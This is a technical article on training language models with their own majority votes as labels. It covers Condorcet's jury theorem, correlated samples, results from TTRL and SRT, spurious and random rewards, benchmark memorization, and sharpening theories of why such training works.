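- Given the problem, including all common causes, the votes are independent.
- All voters have the same competence $p$ on a given problem, and across problems $p$ "tends to exceed" one half. For any distance $\varepsilon$, a competence of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ is at least as likely as one of $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$.

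The accuracy of the majority, averaged over problems, then never falls as the group grows, and it converges to

$$\Pr\left(p > \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12 \Pr\left(p = \tfrac12\right)$$

The earlier formula for adding voters two at a time shows why the second premise is enough for larger groups to do better. Two more voters change the accuracy on a question by an amount proportional to $p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1)$, which has the same size and opposite sign at $p = 0.8$ and $p = 0.2$. In the example, 70% of the questions have $p = 0.8$ and gain accuracy, while 30% have $p = 0.2$ and lose it, so the vote's overall accuracy rises toward 70%.

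High average accuracy is not a substitute for this premise. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine economic advisers who are right with probability 0.99 on the easy half of problems and 0.49 on the difficult half, so a single adviser is right 74% of the time. Adding advisers barely helps on the easy problems, while on the difficult ones the probability that the majority is wrong slowly approaches 1. The majority's overall accuracy is about 71% with 101 advisers and about 51% with 10,001, and it approaches 50% as more are added.

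The theorem fits samples from one model better than it fits people. Voters differ in ability, and no one can list every common cause of their votes. Samples drawn with the same prompt and settings have the same accuracy on each question, and if the software draws them separately, they are independent given the question. The premise that needs checking is competence, meaning that each sample is more likely to be right than wrong, and whether it holds depends on the questions. This premise fails for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, where most of its samples were wrong on the great majority of problems. Voting still raised its accuracy from about 27%, because the theorem covers only two options, while these problems allow many different wrong answers that can split the vote.

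### Samples that share an opening or see each other's answers

Samples that are not drawn separately can be dependent even on a single question. To save computation, a program could write the opening of a solution once and let many samples continue from it. Suppose that on some question the opening is sound with probability 0.6, and that each continuation is correct with probability 0.9 after a sound opening and 0.2 after a bad one. A single sample is right 62% of the time. If 101 samples each write their own opening, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If all 101 continue from one opening, the majority is right only about 60% of the time, because a bad opening makes most of them wrong together. Bay and Yearick note that samples with a long common beginning are more alike than samples that branch early, and in such cases they replace $\rho$ in the formula with the average correlation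 over all pairs.

Samples also stop being independent when they can read each other's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer difficult word problems and then revise their answers over two more rounds. When 30 copies saw one another's answers, their final answers had about as much variety as 1.8 equally common answers, compared with about six when each copy saw only its own previous answer. Individual copies corrected more mistakes than they introduced, by about 8 percentage points, but the group's final vote was no more accurate than that of copies that had revised alone.

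### What a different temperature or prompt can change

Lowering the temperature makes samples more alike by moving each question's accuracy towards 0 or 1, although the samples for each question are still drawn independently. In the example with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2, suppose the whole answer is one token. A temperature of 0.5 changes the accuracies to about 0.94 and 0.06. A single sample is then right 68% of the time instead of 62%, but a large vote still scores 70%. The correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.75 (it reaches 1 at temperature zero), which lowers the limit on the effective number of votes from 3.1 to 1.3.

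Raising the temperature brings the probabilities of one-token answers closer together but never changes their order, so the modal answer stays the same and the vote needs more samples to find it. With written reasoning, temperature affects every token, so the most common final answer can change, though not necessarily for the better. Bay and Yearick predict that settings that spread answers more widely will raise the accuracy at which voting levels off. They have published a plan to test this with at least 200 problems and 256 samples per problem at each setting, but have left the experiment to later work.

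Varying the prompt can help more. If a program picks one of several prompts at random for each sample, the vote converges to the most common answer across the mixture. Suppose one prompt leads the model to the correct answer in 40% of samples and to a wrong answer, 12, in 50%. A second prompt also leads to the correct answer in 40% of samples, but to a different wrong answer, 18, in 50%. With either prompt alone, the vote converges to a wrong answer. An equal mixture gives the correct answer in 40% of samples and each wrong answer in 25%, so the correct answer wins. If both prompts led to 12 in 50% of samples, the vote would still converge to 12.

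Varying the prompts has brought only small gains so far. Yu and colleagues wrote eight prompts for each type of task, such as one asking for algebra and another for estimation, and tested five models on 12 benchmarks. Compared with repeating one prompt, using varied prompts lowered the correlation in 55 of the 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average, which added about 0.3 effective votes. The vote's accuracy rose for some types of task and fell for others, and the average change for each type was within 2 percentage points. In one case, the correlation rose by 90% because the smallest model was guessing on a two-option test and the new prompts pushed it towards option B, which it chose 77% of the time.

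*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers of speakers in city council recordings, all built on one model but given different examples and context. Their accuracies were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The paper attributes the improvement to partly complementary errors and calls it consistent with Condorcet's theorem under weak positive correlation. But three independent classifiers with these accuracies would have reached about 94%, so the vote gained only one point over the best classifier, out of a possible seven or so.

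Even separate models can have strongly correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a panel of nine models that assess other models' outputs, and Bay and Yearick cite an average error correlation of 0.39 from it. Some of that correlation comes from difficult items, on which any set of models would do badly. To account for difficulty, the study simulates judges that vote independently given the correct label and the item's difficulty, and compares their majority vote with the real panel's. If the real panel does worse, the gap measures dependence that difficulty doesn't explain.

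Varying the prompt can bring out knowledge a model already has, but it adds no new evidence about the answer. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the truth itself to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence that every juror has seen, and for samples it is the model together with the prompt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large group could be infallible perhaps only if each member brings independent private evidence, as when many doctors each run their own test on the same patient. Drawing another sample is more like asking the same doctor to read the same test again.

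### Votes in later rounds of training

Majority-vote training adds a dependence that ordinary voting lacks. Within a round, the samples are still independent given the question and the current parameters, but those parameters partly reflect which answer won in earlier rounds.

In the earlier set, the model splits 80 to 20 on every question and the majority is right on 70% of them, so before training a clear vote for one answer is right with probability 0.7. If a round of training raises the majority answer's share to 90% on every question, including those where the majority is wrong, the probability that the majority is right is still 0.7. The stronger agreement is not new evidence for the answer, because it comes from training on the first vote.

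When two answers are almost equally likely, training on the result of one vote can make later votes repeat a chance outcome. On the question with a 36% to 34% split, a vote of 64 samples often returns the less likely answer. Rewarding that answer may make it the more likely one, and the next vote is then likely to return it again. The second vote is not independent evidence of which answer the original model preferred, let alone of which answer is true.

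Two mathematical results describe what happens without such accidents. A theorem in *PowerFlow* (2026) covers training on the average reward over all possible samples. Under its assumptions, repeated rounds move all of the model's probability on a question to the answer that was most likely at the start. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, analyses a different update. With exact answer probabilities, the first round changes the distribution and later rounds leave it unchanged. *SIMIT* also bounds the chance that random variation in a finite sample changes the leading answer over several rounds. Neither result depends on whether the leading answer is correct. Both treat a question in isolation, but in practice votes on other questions change the same parameters and may improve or damage the model's reasoning on this one.

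*Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) models jurors who start out independent and improve with practice, but whose votes become correlated as a consensus forms. Skilled jurors take agreement with their peers as confirmation when it may be a sign of shared error, which strengthens the consensus and holds back their learning. In the baseline case, a jury of three or five ends up less accurate than a single juror who learns alone, and only juries of seven or more can do better. These thresholds don't carry over to language models, because the jury model limits the correlation to at most $1/(n-1)$, or about 0.016 for 64 voters, while the correlations measured across questions for language models are mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

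## The case that majority votes are good enough labels

Despite these limits, models trained on their own majority votes have become more accurate, often by a wide margin. Researchers who favour the method accept that many of the labels are wrong, but argue that wrong labels do less damage than expected and that a model that learns from its correct labels will produce better ones in the next round.

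### One round of training on the vote

The argument for majority-vote labels predates their use in reinforcement learning. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) drew 32 samples per question from Google's PaLM-540B and discarded those whose answer differed from the majority's. They then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning in the rest. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, just short of the 74.4% that the original model reached by majority vote. Majority voting with the fine-tuned model reached 82.1%.

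The researchers did the same with five other datasets, covering reading comprehension, science questions and logical inference. On three of the six, a single answer from the trained model was more accurate than the original model's vote. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the single answer scored 93.0% and the original vote 90.0%. The test questions were different from the training questions, so the model was not trained on its original votes for them. A model trained on all six datasets together also improved on six datasets it had not trained on.

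Huang and colleagues did not check any label against an answer key. They argued that this was safe because, on the GSM8K training questions, labels with more votes were more likely to be correct. Every sample that agreed with the label became training material, so a label with 30 of the 32 votes supplied 30 solutions, compared with 8 for a label with 8 votes. This weighting toward labels with more votes is weaker in TTRL, because GRPO gets no training signal from questions on which all the samples agree.

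### What TTRL and SRT achieved

To test TTRL's continuous loop, Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on the unlabelled questions of four tests: AMC, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024. AIME 2024 consists of 30 harder problems from an American competition, all with whole-number answers. Smaller and harder tests needed more repetition, so they trained on MATH-500 10 times, AMC 30 times and AIME 80 times.

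The table gives pass@1 in per cent before and after training for the six models in the main experiment. The Qwen models come from Alibaba and the Llama model from Meta.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
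| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The best-known result is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, equivalent to solving about twelve problems instead of four. The gain seems repeatable, since Zuo and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with an early version of their code, and the trained models scored 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7% with greedy decoding. Training this model on one test also raised its scores on the others.

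On GPQA Diamond, three of the six models changed by less than two points, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse. Voting itself adds little accuracy on these questions. In Bahuguna's experiment, a vote of 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B was less than three points more accurate than a single sample.

Both founding groups compared their method with gold-label training. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the real answers, and its accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained on majority votes. Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on three collections of problems and tested it on problems outside them, from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With two of the collections, 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset and 919 from earlier AIME competitions, the best accuracy of their method, SRT, matched that of gold-label training. With DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000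 problems, SRT reached 75% of gold-label performance before longer training undid the gains. At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy with all three collections.

### Beating the starting model's vote

Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than its first votes were. After Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC, its pass@1 was more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. The gap is about 17 of the 83 problems, which is probably too many to be explained by unlucky draws in the first votes. In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also ended with a pass@1 above its initial maj@64 on every test.

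The main challenge to the idea of a fixed ceiling is that majority-vote training changes the model's parameters. The modal ceiling, the share of questions whose modal answer is correct, limits how accurate voting can be for a model whose parameters stay the same. On AMC, the accuracy of the vote rose along with pass@1, which suggests that the modal answer changed from wrong to right on some problems. A problem's own label can hardly have caused this, because training on a wrong label pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The more likely cause is training on the other problems, and Wilson and colleagues try to explain how that could happen in their work on gradients.

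Gains over the model's initial majority votes vary in size. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its votes were already right on 37% of the problems, so its final pass@1 of 40.2% is only about one problem better. Shafayat and colleagues also ran SRT directly on test questions and describe the improvement in maj@32 as limited but noticeable.

### Mostly correct rewards from wrong labels

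Training on AIME 2024 worked well even though only 37% of the labels were right. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were right at the same stage, because even a wrong label gives the correct reward of 0 to every wrong sample that differs from it. They call this a "lucky hit" and say it plays a crucial role in TTRL's success.

The size of the effect follows from the vote shares. Let $s$ be the share of samples that match the label and $c$ the share that give the correct answer. If the label is wrong, only these two groups get the wrong reward, so

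$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - s - c$$

If the label is right, reward accuracy is 1. For a whole test with label accuracy $L$, the average is therefore

$$R = L + (1-L)(1-\bar s-\bar c)$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar c$ are averages over the questions with wrong labels. Putting in $L = 0.37$ and $R = 0.92$ gives $\bar s + \bar c \approx 0.13$. On the problems it labelled wrongly, the model scattered its answers so widely that the label and the correct answer together made up only about an eighth of the samples.

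The next table compares two questions, each with ten samples and a wrong majority label. On one question the errors are spread across different answers, and on the other they are all the same answer.

| | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Samples matching the wrong label | 2 | 8 |
| Correct samples | 1 | 2 |
| Samples with other wrong answers | 7, all different | 0 |
| Reward accuracy | 70% | 0% |
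| Advantage of a sample matching the label | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Advantage of a correct sample | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Even when errors are scattered, training penalises the correct sample, which would have had an advantage of +0.9 with gold labels. When the label is wrong, a correct sample's advantage is always $-s$ (before any division by the standard deviation), so scattering shrinks the penalty but cannot make the advantage positive. On such a question, training reinforces only wrong samples.

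Reward accuracy is also high on hard tests for a reason unrelated to voting. A program that gave every sample a reward of 0 would be right about all the wrong samples, so its reward accuracy would be 1 minus pass@1. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, that is roughly 87%, although every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. The 92% from majority voting is only about five points higher. Zuo and colleagues note that weaker models can get more accurate rewards and count this in the method's favour, but this happens because a weaker model produces more wrong samples for the program to mark as wrong. The useful part of the signal comes from the 37% of problems with correct labels, on which every reward is right.

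Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *TR-ICRL*, found the same pattern without changing the model's parameters. Their program first has the model answer similar questions, sends it a reward message saying whether each answer matched the majority, and asks it to reflect on the result. It then puts this exchange in the prompt for the question of interest. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 rose from 7.9% to 18.8%. About 17% of the labels were right, but about 72% of the reward messages were. Telling the model that every answer was wrong would be right more than 80% of the time, because it solves fewer than one problem in five on this test. Spurious reward messages generally helped less than messages based on the vote, but the model still did better with them than with no messages, so some of the gain came from the extra round of reflection.

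### Noisy rewards and improving labels

Zuo and colleagues' second argument is that reinforcement learning tolerates inaccurate rewards. This is easy to show for errors that flip each reward at random with probability $q$, whatever the answer. A correct sample gets an expected reward of $1-q$ and a wrong one gets $q$, so the difference shrinks from 1 to $1-2q$. With $q = 0.2$, the expected advantages are 60% of their proper size but have the right sign, so the update points in the right direction on average. More samples reduce the noise.

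A wrong majority causes a different kind of error, which more samples from the same question only repeat. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, identifies three factors that decide how training turns out: the structure of the errors, the habits a model brings from earlier training, and practical conditions such as the length of training and the supply of correct rewards.

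Some experiments have found little tolerance for wrong labels, even with gold-label methods. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model on clean and on partly wrong labels, using plain GRPO and five newer algorithms. With wrong labels, the newer algorithms did no better than GRPO, and all of them did worse than training on clean data. On AIME problems, accuracy began to collapse after 400 steps with the wrong labels but kept rising with the clean ones.

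The third argument is that labels improve as the model does. On AMC, Zuo and colleagues saw pass@1 and the accuracy of the vote rise together, so later rounds had better labels than earlier ones. But better labels may not have caused much of the gain. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model label all the questions once and kept those labels throughout training. This method reached about the same accuracy as ordinary SRT and was more stable.

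### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The gains may not depend on the labels at all. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of problems and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training. Only the reward differed between runs.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
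| Matching the starting model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For this model on this test, a large gain is very weak evidence that the labels were good. Majority voting achieved 93% of the gain from correct answers, as the first two rows show. Training only on questions with wrong majorities, where label accuracy was zero, still achieved 83% (third row), and random rewards achieved 74%. The close match between TTRL and gold-label training on MATH-500 is therefore also very weak evidence of good labels.

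Random rewards can improve a model even though the expected advantage of every sample is zero, so the rewards favour no answer. Shao and colleagues point to clipping as the explanation. Clipping is a rule in GRPO that limits how far training can change a token's probability before the model draws new samples. They calculate that with random rewards, clipping on balance pushes the model towards whatever it already tends to do. When they switched clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

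Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers before training on random rewards, although it could not run the code. That share rose to more than 90% afterward. Answers with code were right about 61% of the time, well above its average. Making the model begin with the words "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

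### Answer format and memorized problems

Some of the gain may come from learning to present an answer. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them understated the starting model's accuracy. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could therefore have produced the same improvement without training.

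TTRL's figures suggest something similar. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle one. A model limited only by its mathematical ability would do best on the easiest problems. Qwen's answers to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, so many of them may have been cut off or continued past the solution. After training, the average was 624 tokens and the score was 71.2%. On the hardest level, where mathematical ability presumably matters more, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues interpret the smaller gain as a sign that the model knew too little to learn from the hardest problems.

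*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses this effect, applying TTRL-style training to show how much a benchmark score depends on a model's familiarity with the type of task.

The model may also have seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed 42% of the AMC problems and 20% of the AIME 2024 problems, but none from AIME 2025, which appeared after its release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards switches such a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

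Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long, randomly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. Shao and colleagues also found that rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, where the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test has 30 problems, so even the largest of these gains amounts to little more than one problem.

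Some researchers dispute that memorization explains why random rewards help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training problems come from none of the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. The model could still have memorized the test problems, however. The paper argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third position, that random rewards help because the model is already strong. As support, it cites evidence that the effect of clipping is too small to guide training and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

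### Results on other model families

If the gains came only from behaviour or memorised data specific to Qwen, TTRL should fail on other models. After Shao and colleagues raised this issue, Zuo and colleagues added experiments on several of them. The scores below are again pass@1 before and after training, in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 |
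| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 1.9 → 2.5 | 16.3 → 22.9 | 42.3 → 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

All five models improved on AMC and MATH-500, though usually by less than the Qwen2.5 models did. On AIME, three of the four weaker models hardly changed. The result for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B is hard to attribute to answer format, because this model had already been trained extensively in written reasoning and could use up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Memorization is also a less likely explanation for Llama-3.1-8B's 15-point gain on MATH-500 in the main experiment, because the model could complete very few of the benchmark's problems from memory.

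Shao and colleagues got a different result when they ran TTRL on ten models. It consistently improved the Qwen models but rarely improved the Llama models or OLMo2, a family of models with public training data. Differences in set-up may explain part of the disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% on MATH-500 in their tests, while Zuo and colleagues measured 48.6% for the Llama model of that size.

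A gain on another model family does not prove that the votes were informative either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on "questions" that were strings of random tokens. When an instruction to solve the maths problem came before each string, accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. These models can evidently improve a great deal without any information about which answers are right, so a test of majority voting needs a comparison with random rewards on the same model. In the revised summary of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

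*Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. It also warns that any reward can look useful on benchmarks older than the model. Wu and colleagues avoid that problem by using random arithmetic, but they compared correct, random and deliberately wrong rewards and did not test ordinary majority votes.

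## The case that training on votes only strengthens existing preferences

Models can improve a lot when trained on random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. Some researchers think majority-vote training works in much the same way, by shifting probability towards answers the model already prefers. They call this sharpening, and they argue that it raises accuracy only where those answers are correct.

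*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) introduced sharpening to explain why models often improve when they train on their own outputs. The data-processing inequality implies that processing a message cannot add information about its source, so such a model should learn nothing it does not already contain. The paper proposes that models hold knowledge that ordinary sampling does not bring out. A model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to a finished solution, but finding its most probable solution may take an impractically long search. Training does some of that search in advance and stores the result in the parameters. To support this explanation, the researchers drew 50 samples per question and kept the one the model rated most probable. Across six tasks and seven models, this often beat greedy decoding.

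He et al. apply the idea to majority votes and draw the stronger conclusion that repeated training settles on whichever answer won the first vote.

### One full step on one question

Their derivation starts from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for matching the vote and penalizes it for moving away from its current behaviour. For one question, the objective is

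$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current model's distribution over samples, and $r(y)$ is 1 if sample $y$ ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution $\pi$ is from the current one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance.

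Let $p$ be the majority answer's share before the update and $q$ its share afterwards. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the cheapest way to get from $p$ to $q$ is to scale all samples with the majority answer by one factor and all other samples by another. The objective then reduces to

$$q-\beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

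$$\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A full step, one that reaches this optimum, therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72. The table shows repeated full steps on a question where a wrong answer starts with 45% probability and the correct answer with 35%. Each later step starts from the model produced by the previous step and uses a new vote among that model's answers. The same wrong answer wins every vote.

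| Full steps taken | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct. If the first two shares were swapped, the same three steps would raise accuracy on this question from 45% to 94%.

Real training moves more slowly because the program makes only a small update after each vote. He and colleagues model this by assuming that each update covers some fraction of the distance to the optimum. If that fraction is a tenth, the first update raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.45 to 0.47 instead of 0.69, and the program needs about a dozen updates to match one full step.

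They checked the prediction by training a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with votes of 1,024 samples. Each majority answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples. Their shares rose at each of the first ten steps and reached 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50, and no majority answer lost its lead. However, the odds of the majority answer did not grow by a constant factor. On one problem, they grew by about 18% per update over the first ten steps and about 60% per update between steps 15 and 20.

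A constant factor would be surprising anyway, because He and colleagues' default training runs include no penalty for moving away from the current model. Without that penalty, nothing in the runs corresponds to $e^{1/\beta}$, and the size of each step depends on the learning rate and other settings. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of the change than its speed.

### The convergence theorem

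He and colleagues' theorem describes what happens if the loop continues indefinitely on one question. It makes two assumptions:

- The majority answer is the same in every round.
- Every update increases that answer's share of the probability.

The majority answer's share then converges to 1. The relative probabilities of the samples that end in this answer do not change, so if a third of them reached it through faulty reasoning at the start, a third still do at the end. If every round takes a full step, the combined share of all other answers is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round, which is about 0.37 when $\beta = 1$.

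The second assumption is slightly too weak, because a share can keep rising by ever smaller amounts and level off at, say, 60%. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. GRPO cannot meet this condition in every round, since a question has no effect on the update when all its samples agree. With eight samples and a majority share of 0.94, all the samples agree about 60% of the time. These rounds slow convergence but do not change the answer the model converges to.

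If the theorem held for every question, the accuracy of a single sample would level off at the accuracy of the first vote, so a fall below the starting accuracy needs another explanation. In one experiment, He and colleagues drew eight samples for each of 1,024 questions, fixed the rewards according to the initial votes, and made 1,024 updates without drawing new samples. The model came to match those votes every time, as the formula predicts, but its accuracy on three separate competition tests dropped to zero. The theorem covers one question at a time, so it cannot explain damage that spread to questions outside the training set.

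### When the majority answer can change

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that training never changes the majority answer. Under that assumption, a wrong majority answer stays wrong, but the main dispute is whether training can change it.

He and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that a large vote almost always returns the model's most common answer, and that rewarding this answer only extends its lead. They consider eight samples, the number in their default runs, enough for reasonable stability. Whether eight is enough depends on how close the top answers are. On the question in the table, if the remaining 20% is spread over many rare answers, the correct answer would win about 38% of votes with eight samples, 18% with 64, and 0.02% with 1,024. The four-problem check used 1,024 samples, a size at which an answer other than the most common one almost never wins.

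If the steps are large, one lucky vote can change which answer training converges on. If the correct answer won the first vote on this question, a full step with $\beta = 1$ would raise its probability from 0.35 to 0.59 and cut the wrong answer's from 0.45 to 0.28. The correct answer would then probably win later votes, and training would converge on it. With small steps, one lucky vote is not enough to put the correct answer ahead, and the wrong answer wins most of the other votes.

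The theorem requires the probability that a vote misses the modal answer, which Wang and colleagues call $V$, to be close to zero in every round. Their analysis holds the model fixed and applies to each update separately, so it does not guarantee that $V$ will be close to zero throughout a run.

Even with very large votes, the assumption could fail if training on other questions also changed the answers to this one. In the idealised update, the leader stays in front because the probabilities of all other answers shrink by the same proportion. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all questions, so an update for the whole batch could raise the leader from 12% to 15% while raising a rival from 11% to 20%.

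Wilson and colleagues estimated that nearly all of the change in a model's output on a question came from the other questions in the batch. The question's own part of the update accounted for between 0.09% and 0.38% of the change for two Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, and 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 64. A derivation that treats each question alone therefore leaves out the source of nearly all the change in the model's output on that question, although the omitted part may still push in the same direction.

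### Exponential tilting

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan reach a similar conclusion in their work on how many samples a reliable vote needs. They show that the best response to TTRL's reward is an exponentially tilted version of the original distribution, in which the probability of each sample with the majority answer is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

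This is the same formula as for a full step, but with a different starting point. He et al. measure the penalty from the current model, so repeated steps can raise the majority answer's probability to 1. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan measure it from the original model, so the optimum doesn't change as long as the same answer keeps winning. With $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer in the table would stop at 0.69, and it would approach 1 only if $\beta$ approached 0. The difference is mostly theoretical, because Cordero-Encinar and Duncan used $\beta = 0.001$ in their experiments. The factor is then $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits, and the optimum is practically 1.

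They also prove that stronger tilting makes the majority answer easier to certify, because it widens the gap between that answer and the runner-up. For the question in the table, their approximation shows that the number of samples needed to certify the wrong answer at a 10% error rate falls from about 370 to about 17 after one full step. The model would look much more reliable on this question even though its accuracy had fallen from 35% to 20%.

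If training only tilted the model's answers to each question toward those it already preferred, a single sample could become about as accurate as the original vote, but the vote itself would hardly change. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's results can be used to check this. They trained four models on MATH-500 with a reward that measures how clearly the leading answer beats the runner-up. This reward also sharpens the distribution of answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with votes of 16 samples.

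| Model | Single sample before | Vote before | Single sample after | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 57.7 | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 73.5 | 80.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.1 | 59.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.4 | 36.5 | 72.0 | 78.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B fits the prediction closely. Its single-sample accuracy rose to just above what its majority vote had scored before training, and the majority vote improved by less than three points. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan suspect that the model's most common answer is often wrong because the model lacks the necessary mathematics, and that training therefore pushes it toward wrong answers. They did not test this directly.

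The Qwen models do not fit this account. Majority-vote accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose 26 points. Fewer votes lost to unlucky sampling can explain only about three of those points, since a vote of 100 samples from the untrained model scored 62.2%. Better formatting may explain some of the rest, because the share of winning answers in the required format rose from 87.8% to 99.5%. About half the gain remains, and it must come from problems on which the leading answer changed from wrong to right. The model had probably seen many of the problems before, so it may have recalled the correct answers from memory, but strengthening its existing preference on each question separately would not have made those answers win the vote.

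### Twenty-five problems trained one at a time

He and colleagues also looked for sharpening on individual problems. They picked 25 at random from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately, for 100 passes with eight samples per pass. After each pass they checked whether the model's greedy answer was correct.

The model's correctness changed in only three of the 25 runs, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the kind of answer it had started with, whether right or wrong.

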